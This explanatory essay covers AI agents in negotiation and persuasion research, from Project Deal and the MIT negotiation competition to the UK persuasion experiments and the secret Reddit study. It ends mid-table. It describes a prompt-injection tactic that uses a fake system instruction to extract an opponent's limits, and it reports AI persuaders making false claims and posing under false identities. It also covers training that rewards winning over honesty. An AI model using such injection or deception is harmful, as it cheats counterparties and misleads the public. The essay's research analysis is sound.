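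A fairly inexpensive experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The researchers could tell a model, in a random half of its negotiations, to bargain as hard as it can without making false claims. If its share were no lower in those negotiations, lying had gained it little, and developers could forbid it without leaving users worse off.

### Equal totals, different bargaining

In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu (a different Zhu) and colleagues (2026) put people, several leading language models and customised Bayesian agents into the same multiplayer bargaining games. Bayesian agents are programs that assign probabilities to what they don't know and revise them as evidence comes in.

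People and language models gained about the same surplus overall, but the models made cautious proposals that gave ground, while people proposed trades that matched ideas of fairness, which others rejected more often. The students and GPT-5 may also have reached similar results in the job negotiation in quite different ways, which an average share of the surplus can't show.

The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though other players frequently rejected their aggressive proposals. Larger gains from the accepted proposals can outweigh the rejections. For example, if two players each make ten proposals, one who gains 10 from each of 3 accepted proposals ends up with 30, while one who gains 3 from each of 8 ends up with 24. In these games, general-purpose models matched people, but a program customised for the contest still beat both.

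## Negotiating agents in real and simulated trade

Some people already negotiate with software at work. Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the phone company Vodafone all use AI agents to handle deals with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

Pactum is one company that sells this software. Its co-founder Martin Rand studied negotiation at Harvard under teachers including Chris Voss, a former FBI negotiator. Fortune (2021) reported that the course inspired him to try to replace one of the two human negotiators with a machine.

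### Suppliers that nobody had time for

Walmart first tried Pactum on some of its "long tail" vendors, which supply niche products in small volumes, according to BrainStation's *Walmart Automates Supplier Negotiations with AI Platform Pactum*. Negotiating contracts like these may not be worth a human buyer's time. For example, if a buyer costs $60 an hour and needs five hours to win a 1% discount on a $20,000 contract, the company would spend $300 to save $200.

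Pactum's customers set limits on its negotiating software before launch. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, these limits can differ by region, product category or business unit, and anything outside them goes to the customer's own staff. The software checks suppliers' contact details, translates every negotiation and can run thousands at once. Suppliers can refuse, and in a sample campaign two agree to take payment by virtual card while a third declines and stays on invoices. But the customer can approach reluctant suppliers again with one click.

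Companies differ in how much of a negotiation they delegate to AI. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart's system negotiates replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. Maersk's software got better prices after more rounds of negotiation with a particular supplier.

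Pactum's marketing suggests that its software is meant both to beat suppliers and to make deals that nobody had time to negotiate. The company offers to reach every supplier, and asks which of them "are leaving value behind". The software works for the buyer, but that doesn't mean the supplier has to lose.

Revilla and Saenz write that Pactum's chatbots cut costs and improve working capital, the money a company has available for daily business. A company can improve its working capital by paying bills later. Suppose a supplier borrows at 10% a year and a retailer at 4%. On a $100,000 invoice, payment 30 days sooner is worth about $820 to the supplier and costs the retailer about $330, so a $500 discount for early payment leaves both better off. If the retailer instead persuades the supplier to wait an extra 30 days, the retailer gains about $330 and the supplier loses about $820. The retailer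 could report either deal as a success, the first as a saving and the second as better working capital.

The buyer's savings therefore can't show whether suppliers gained or lost. Revilla and Saenz describe Vodafone's savings as significant, but that doesn't establish how much of them the software caused. A better test would be to use the software with a random half of the suppliers and compare their terms with those of the other half. Closing rates are also ambiguous, since a small vendor might accept because the offer is good or because it can't risk annoying Walmart.

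Some suppliers are wary of automated negotiation in general. They want to compete on more than price, and those without a current contract often suspect that the buyer is using them only to pressure the existing supplier, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. Thunderbird's *Pactum’s AI Contract Negotiations*, a business-school teaching case, also describes difficulty maintaining supplier relationships. Those relationships may matter more to a company like Walmart than a small discount, because it will need many of the same vendors next year.

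### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. The participants were 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. Anthropic turned each employee's answers into instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking with the employees.

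The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in their belongings and exchanged them. One employee's agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In the real market and one of these, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees didn't know which market was real or how the markets differed until they had completed a survey about the results.

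The company estimated the effect of a better agent by comparing prices for the same item across the four markets:

price = item's typical price + market effect + 2.68 × S − 2.45 × B

Here S is 1 if the seller's agent used Opus and 0 if it used Haiku, and B is the same for the buyer's agent. An Opus seller therefore got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are 12–13% of the average price, which was $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

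Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the price differences partly reflect that rather than how well it bargained.

The two effects almost cancel if both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, changing the expected price by only $0.23 (2.68 − 2.45). On price, then, the stronger model mostly helps its user at the expense of someone with a weaker one. This gives everyone a reason to upgrade once others do, which is part of the argument that people need capable agents for defence.

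### Losing without noticing

Anthropic reports that people with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence from people who had both models is less clear. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.345), but if 61% of all such people preferred Opus, the same share as in this sample, a test this small would detect it only about one time in six. The survey therefore doesn't show that people can't tell the difference. Participants also saw their results from all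 four markets. A poor agent would be harder to spot in ordinary life, where someone who sells a bike for $38 sees only that deal and not the $65 another agent would have got.

Anthropic sells both models, so it benefits from finding that the more expensive one gets better deals. But Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller effect in the same direction. In simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than when both agents were equally capable. The gap may be bigger for used goods because something like a broken bike has no standard price.

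"Stronger" here means better at bargaining, not necessarily newer. In PieArena, GPT-5 out-haggled the later GPT-5.2. A poor agent can also cost its user money without being outsmarted. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900.

Project Deal offered little evidence that people could make up for a weaker model with better instructions. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard and others told theirs to be nice. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant benefit. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. The agents did follow instructions about style, including one employee's request for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

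Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel, in which employees at six offices sent agents to trade books. The company reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions to how well an agent negotiated. The main problem was that agents knew too little about the people they represented, so even a skilled negotiator could pursue the wrong book. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent could tell which of two books the owner preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

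### The MIT negotiation competition

Agents' instructions made a noticeable difference in a much larger experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. The journal PNAS published the study in 2026.

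Every agent used the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, with little randomness in its wording, so differences in results came mainly from the prompts. In Project Deal, the models differed too.

After a practice round, each agent negotiated twice with every other agent in each of three exercises. One was a price haggle over a chair. In the others, a landlord and tenant negotiated a rental contract and a recruiter and candidate negotiated a job, with several issues to trade. The researchers used four measures:

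1. Value claimed was what the agent got for itself. In the chair haggle, this was the gap between the agreed price and what the agent could get elsewhere.
2. Value created was both sides' points added together, in the exercises with several issues.
3. Subjective value was the other side's impression of the agent, the relationship, the process and the result.
4. Efficiency was the number of messages, with fewer being better.

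The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy. Dominance meant being assertive and pressing for one's own interests. The two are separate, so a prompt can score high on both. The researchers then estimated how an agent's results varied with these ratings:

result = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

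Across all negotiations, warmer agents claimed more value, created more value and left a better impression. More dominant agents claimed more value in the price negotiation.

### What a failed deal costs

One agent, called The Art of the Deal, had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan, and it struggled to claim value.

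Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. Warm agents reached deals more often than cold ones because they kept the other side negotiating, but they earned somewhat fewer points in the multi-issue negotiations that ended in a deal.

The size of that advantage depends on what an agent gets if the talks fail. Its average result is

d × v + (1 − d) × f

where d is the share of negotiations that end in a deal, v is the average number of points in those deals, and f is the number of points for no deal. In the multi-issue exercises, f was 500 and the most an agent could earn was 3,500.

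Suppose a ruthless agent averages 2,200 points per deal but closes only half its negotiations, while a warm one averages 1,800 and closes 90%. If the negotiator's alternative to a deal is worth f = 500 points, the ruthless agent averages 1,350 points per negotiation and the warm one 1,670. At f = 1,300, both average 1,750, and the ruthless agent does better when the alternative is worth more than that.

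In the chair negotiation, dominant agents claimed more value even when failed talks were included. An agent called Therapist 2.0 combined dominance with warmth. According to MIT Sloan, it was prompted to put building rapport above everything else, but also to use what it learned from listening to get "every drop of value" it could. It closed deals, claimed and created value, and left its counterparts satisfied.

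An agent that is both warm and dominant does well, probably because warmth helps it close deals and dominance helps it get good terms. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for an interaction in which warmth makes dominance more effective, but found no significant one.

Therapist 2.0 also shows that a warm negotiator may not be kind. It asked about the other side's concerns to profit from the answers, using social reading for social influence. Its counterparts were satisfied, but that doesn't show they got a fair share, just as the fairness ratings in Project Deal didn't show that people there had.

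### The agent that asked for secrets

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection, a trick that depends on the opponent being a language model. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, hoping it will obey them. Inject+Voss sent its opponent a message disguised as a system instruction, asking for the opponent's planned offers, including its best one, and falsely promising that the answer would stay private.

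The agent then asked a question that Chris Voss teaches, "How am I supposed to do that?", whenever the opponent offered less than it had secretly revealed it would accept. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value. But its opponents rated it among the lowest for subjective value, which hurt its position in the competition.

This is deception in the sense used here, because the opponent gave up valuable information after receiving a false assurance, and Inject+Voss profited. A negotiator who lies about their budget still has to guess the other side's limit, whereas Inject+Voss got its opponent to reveal much of that information.

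Walsh points out in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate. The trick therefore mainly threatens people who delegate negotiation to AI agents. If a company writes its lowest price in its agent's instructions, an opponent can try to extract that price.

The overall winner, NegoMate, used a less sneaky method. Before negotiating, it followed a prompt to reason step by step about its goals, the importance of each issue and when to walk away. MIT Sloan notes that it could do this before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, which no human could realistically match.

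### Would warmth work on people?

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that to succeed against an AI agent "you may still need to act like a human". No people negotiated in the competition, so it didn't test this or whether warm agents do better than cold ones against people.

The best evidence that the results might carry over to people comes from ratings of how negotiators came across. AI agents filled in the questionnaires about their counterparts, and Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.576 between ratings of this sort and people's, so one set accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. This makes it reasonable to expect people to like warm agents. It is much weaker evidence that people would walk away from cold ones, which matters because the warm agents' advantage depended on avoiding failed deals.

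People may not walk away from negotiations very often. In PieArena's property sale, 82 of the 89 students reached a deal with GPT-5, so a warmer negotiator could have added at most seven more. However, the students had an incentive to agree, and strangers selling things online would presumably give up more often.

The competition also doesn't show that warmth caused the better results, even between AI agents, because nobody assigned warmth at random. Entrants knew the judges would score the impression their agents made, so those who read the rules carefully may have written prompts that were both warmer and better in other ways. Adding a few friendly sentences to a random half of the prompts would have separated the effect of warmth from that of the entrant's skill.

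The deals were one-off, but this is less of a problem than it might seem. The agents in the competition also met only for single deals, with no memory of earlier ones, so their warmth can't have helped them by building a reputation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that warmth could matter even more when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly.

Unequal power is a bigger difficulty. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. A small vendor that sells mostly to one large retailer is in this position. The retailer, which can buy from someone else, also has a high f in the formula above. Both facts mean the retailer loses less by being ruthless.

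People generally take this kind of leverage into account, but language models may not. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four models, including in six scenarios with unequal power. People adapted to the situation, while the models opened at the extremes of the bargaining zone regardless of their leverage. If the competition's agents were similarly insensitive, their results would be weak evidence of how a person with few alternatives behaves.

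### Hard offers and soft words

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported in December that Yale was highlighting a study of which of five leading models does best when two agents bargain. The notice didn't name the models or the winner, but its description matches the study released in April by Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and DeepSeek-V3. All five date from 2025, so the results don't show which agent to use now.

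An aggressive opening offer doesn't require a cold manner, so the success of such offers in that study need not contradict the MIT competition. A seller can be charming while asking for twice what an item is worth and then coming down slowly.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute this approach's success to price discrimination, which means charging each buyer according to what they are willing to pay. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 per item meets two buyers, one who can pay up to 90 and another who can pay up to 60. At a fixed price of 60, the seller makes 20 from each, for a total of 40. At a fixed price of 90, only the first buyer pays, and the seller makes 50. If the seller instead opens at 100 and comes down by 10 at a time, and each buyer accepts the first price within their limit, the first pays 90 and the second pays 60, so the seller makes 70.

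The first buyer's mistake is impatience. They would have saved 30 by refusing until the price reached 60. Agents that give way quickly make the same mistake for their users. There is some evidence that patience helps human buyers too. Bergemann and colleagues cite research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid lower prices.

In the same study, strong models took a similar share of the surplus whether an item cost $20 or $2,000. Weaker models did well only on expensive items, where the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits was wide enough to make up for poor bargaining. This suggests that people with weak agents would lose a larger share of the surplus on cheap purchases, where few would bother to check whether they could have done better.

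## Models trained and tested to persuade people

A persuader succeeds by changing someone's mind and need not give anything up to do so, whereas a negotiator who wins someone over still has to agree terms with them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has run some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion with Oxford and other universities. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* explains that the institute saw little evidence of anyone using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale, but thought this might change and wanted safeguards to rest on evidence. To get that evidence, the researchers trained models to be more persuasive. Although their purpose was measurement, they rewarded the models only for changing people's minds.

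### Measuring a changed mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) covers three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

Each participant answered three questions to rate their agreement with a randomly chosen policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a model that tried to persuade them to support the policy, and answered the same questions again. Others read a single written message instead, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between a group's average final rating and the control group's, after adjusting for participants' initial ratings.

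Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, the people who talked to the model finish at 56 and the control group finishes at 46. The effect is 10 points, because the first group rose by 11 points and would have risen by 1 anyway. This could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a fifth of them moved by 50, so it doesn't show that 10% of people switched sides.

In *This House Debates AI*, raters judged who argued better in 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and 20 experienced human debaters. The model won 51.2% of them. These judgments don't measure whether the debates changed anyone's mind. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that making people think better of a message does not necessarily change their attitudes.

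### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. In the first, imitation, they trained a model further on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

The second used a reward model, which is a model trained to score another model's output. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict from an unfinished conversation how persuaded the person would be at the end. At each turn of a new conversation, a language model drafted 12 possible replies (20 in the last experiment), the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

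The reward model therefore learned from how real people's attitudes changed, whereas some other researchers train persuasive models on simulated audiences. It did not score replies for accuracy.

This method changes which replies people see but not the model that writes them, so removing the reward model leaves the original model as truthful as before. Imitation changes the model, so it could in principle affect its behaviour in other tasks, but the experiments measured only its behaviour while persuading.

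The table compares these two methods with an ordinary update that OpenAI made to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. The first two rows are for openly available models that the researchers had first trained for general conversation.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points out of 100) | Effect on the share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
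| Imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Imitation barely helped, although the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) lists it among the techniques that can raise persuasiveness by up to 51%. That percentage is a relative gain, so a model that moves people by 8 points would move them by 12 after a 50% improvement.

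Instructions also affected how persuasive a model was. The researchers compared eight prompts, including ones that recommended storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective prompt told the model to focus on facts and evidence, which made it 27% more persuasive than a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible.

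Making models bigger helped less. The researchers estimate that training with ten times as much computing power would add 1.59 points, and a hundred times as much 3.19, still less than GPT-4o gained from one update. With the reward model, a small version of Llama that almost anyone could run was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the most advanced model, and can avoid large companies' safeguards by using a small open one.

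Personalisation, which people often fear most, added less than one point. The researchers gave models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in later experiments added details such as age, education and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one, or for interactive messages. In the much larger British experiments, however, conversation changed attitudes significantly more than a static message did.

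### More claims, and more false ones

The most persuasive conversations tended to contain the most factual claims. The researchers used one version of GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 claims and a second to search the web and score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The second version's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The accuracy of GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. AISI suggests that a model that has to keep producing claims may run out of good ones.

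The researchers also selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, given the language model, training and prompt used. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained 22.1 claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

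The false claims do not seem to have made these conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive than conditions with the same total number of claims but fewer false ones.

The evidence for an overall trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is stronger than the evidence that training AI to persuade makes it less truthful, which is how these results are often summarised. The reward model, the only successful persuasion training in the table, reduced accurate claims by about two in every hundred. Imitation made models more accurate. The large losses came from a prompt and from an OpenAI update that nobody has shown was aimed at persuasion. The experiments do show that a developer who measures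 only persuasion can lose a good deal of accuracy without noticing.

### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who are good at persuasion could do as well as AI. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. This time the AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with a page of instructions but no training in persuasion.

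The models' human rivals included members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they practised on real participants. The best performers could win £1,000. Everyone communicated by text, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

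The AI moved people by 13.9 points on average in the first two experiments. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than the AI's. No individual persuader did better than the AI, but the debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each, a small sample for judging any one of them.

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 debaters. A training tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The debaters still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

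One condition did close the gap, and it involved handicapping the AI. Unrestricted, the AI wrote messages of 294 words and sent them in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. The researchers slowed the AI down and tried to hold it to the debaters' length. Models are bad at counting words, so the researchers corrected the target each day using the formula

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

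Here ℓ is the new target, E is the debaters' average length, p is the share of planned conversations already completed, and M is the AI's average length so far. If the debaters average 50 words and the AI has averaged 60 halfway through the experiment, the target for the second half is (50 − 30) / 0.5 = 40 words.

The restricted AI averaged 55 words and did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted one, so it was level with the coached debaters. It was probably still slightly better than the uncoached debaters, who had trailed the unrestricted AI by 6.0 points. If we compare across the two experiments, speed and length account for roughly 70% of the unrestricted AI's lead over uncoached debaters (4.2 / 6.0). The rest might come from what the AI said or from differences between the experiments.

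### Why volume might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could fit more factual claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between people and AI was no longer significant.

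Restricting the AI's speed and length made it less persuasive, and the researchers could show this because they assigned the restriction at random. But the missing claims may not be the reason, since the restriction also made the AI seem more human, less enjoyable to talk to and less understanding. The largest falls, though, were in how strong people thought its arguments were and how much they felt they had learned.

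The data offer little evidence that the debaters would have done better by using stories and careful listening instead of competing with the AI on facts. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

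A fairer complaint is that the chat software slowed people down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop anyone using AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared paragraphs. Since speed and length seem to explain most of the AI's advantage, these restrictions may have made it look larger than it would be in practice.

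### Raising money for charity

Debaters train to impress judges, so the researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 points, and the AI moved them 5.9 points more.

The last experiment measured donations. After a conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers took part, from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

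Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The 14.7p difference between the two is fairly precise, with a 95% range of 11.3p to 18.1p. The ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been as small as 1.5p or as large as 11.6p.

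This result may not be due to the number of facts Claude presented. The researchers chose a different strategy for it because earlier work had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Participants found Claude more empathetic than the canvassers and rated it higher on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, with the biggest gap for helping them form a plan to give. But people who have just been persuaded may well rate everything about the conversation more highly, so these ratings can't show which technique worked.

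The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium. They usually talk to people in person, where a donor may find it awkward to say no. Their loss shows only that Claude was better at raising money by text, not at fundraising in general.

### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people re-rated their issues, most about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when people received a new £1 after about four and a half months.

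About six-sevenths of the effect went away, which is the best reason to doubt that one conversation with a chatbot will transform anyone's politics. But some of it remained months after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. That is hard to explain if people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, and this matters more now that many people talk to the same assistant every day.

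The researchers did not plan the follow-up before the experiments began, so its results deserve slightly less confidence than the main ones. But it answers the complaint that they measured attitudes only minutes after the conversation.

### Paid attention

Participants earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to spend some of that time discussing politics. Most people don't want to spend fifteen minutes arguing about policy with a machine, and they can end the conversation. AISI and the University of Oxford accept that this could limit the effects outside a study.

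The objection applies more to the size of the effects than to the comparison with people, because the debaters had the same paid audience as the AI and still lost. But a campaign that cares about total influence would want to know how many people start a conversation and how many finish it, and an experiment that pays people to stay doesn't measure either.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. Warning people that a model is biased can have some effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 correct misconceptions about economic policy that 2,144 Americans held. Telling people that the model was biased against their party made the corrections 28% less effective.

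### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of paying people for their attention by experimenting on users of r/changemyview without telling them. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder.

Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers told the moderators that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify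 going ahead.

The researchers also had a separate AI read people's old posts and guess their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the prompt, in which the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". They presumably did this so that it wouldn't refuse.

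On r/changemyview, users can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The AI accounts received 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported in its headline that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than humans.

That claim deserves much less weight than the British results. A delta records that the person who posted the opinion found a comment convincing, but there were no ratings before and after, and no control group. The comparison with human commenters is also doubtful, since many of them may have been writing a quick sentence or two, while every bot comment was meant to persuade. And an argument from someone claiming to have survived a rape can persuade because of who seems to be making it, so it is hard to separate the model's skill at arguing from the advantage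 of a false identity.

The profiling may not even have helped much. The British experiments found little benefit from personalisation, although they used different methods and different people.

The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit then said it was making formal legal demands. Soon afterwards, the university told 404 Media that the researchers themselves had decided not to publish, so no journal has reviewed the results.

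A field experiment could have been run differently. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who approached it first, and cited earlier studies it had taken part in. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting to anyone. Participants in the British experiments also sometimes did not know they were talking to an AI, but they had agreed to take part in a study.

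### Whether a flood of facts is manipulation

Many people would say that giving someone facts is the opposite of manipulating them, because the listener ends up better informed. On this view, an AI that changes minds by supplying evidence should worry us no more than a good encyclopaedia does.

This argument depends on listeners being able to tell which facts are true, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that they mostly couldn't. People were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and the two were about equally associated with persuasion. A listener who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds to consider each one, and no time to look any of them up.

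These false claims appear to count as deception as defined here, because they recur and help the persuader, even if true claims would work just as well.

It is harder to say whether persuading people with many true claims is manipulation, because that depends on why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which their data can't distinguish. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about the claims themselves. The first two look like ordinary persuasion. The third is closer to manipulation, because a long list would work as well with weak points as with good ones.

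Researchers could test this by giving people equally long lists of strong and weak arguments. They could also tell some participants afterwards which claims were false and measure how much of the change in their opinions remained.

The models argued for whichever side the researchers had assigned. Someone who hears 37 reasons for a policy and none against it may be badly informed even if every claim is true. Human campaigners also argue one side, but whoever controls the AI can do so in thousands of conversations at once and use the records to improve the next version. Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and code but only 24 example transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with how well they persuaded people could be used to train persuasive models.

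The accuracy problem, at least, looks fixable. In the 2026 experiments, some of the models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Since listeners can't check the claims, a persuasive AI's truthfulness will depend on the people who build it and write its instructions.

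## Models trained to win customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), two Stanford University researchers, trained language models to win an audience's approval and then checked whether the models had become less honest. This training changed the models themselves, whereas the reward model in the British experiments only chose among replies that another model had written. The researchers call competitive success that reduces alignment "Moloch's Bargain", which is also the paper's title.

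### Training on whatever wins

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon's product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For all three tasks, the models had instructions to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. The paper gives two film characters as examples, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages. The characters saw only the messages, so they couldn't tell whether a feature in a pitch was invented.

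El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages and the audience votes. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it, and the losing message is thrown away. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what all 20 characters thought. It minimises

loss = −log p(winning message) − λ × [sum, over the 20 characters, of log p(character's thoughts)]

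where p is the probability the model gives to a piece of text and λ, which sets the weight of the predictions, is 1. A vote shows only which pitch won, while a comment may show that a shopper liked the part about battery life. Neither method rewards accuracy.

### What the training changed

El and Zou trained small, 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o judged the test messages. The table shows each trained model's win rate against its untrained version and the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged.

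| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
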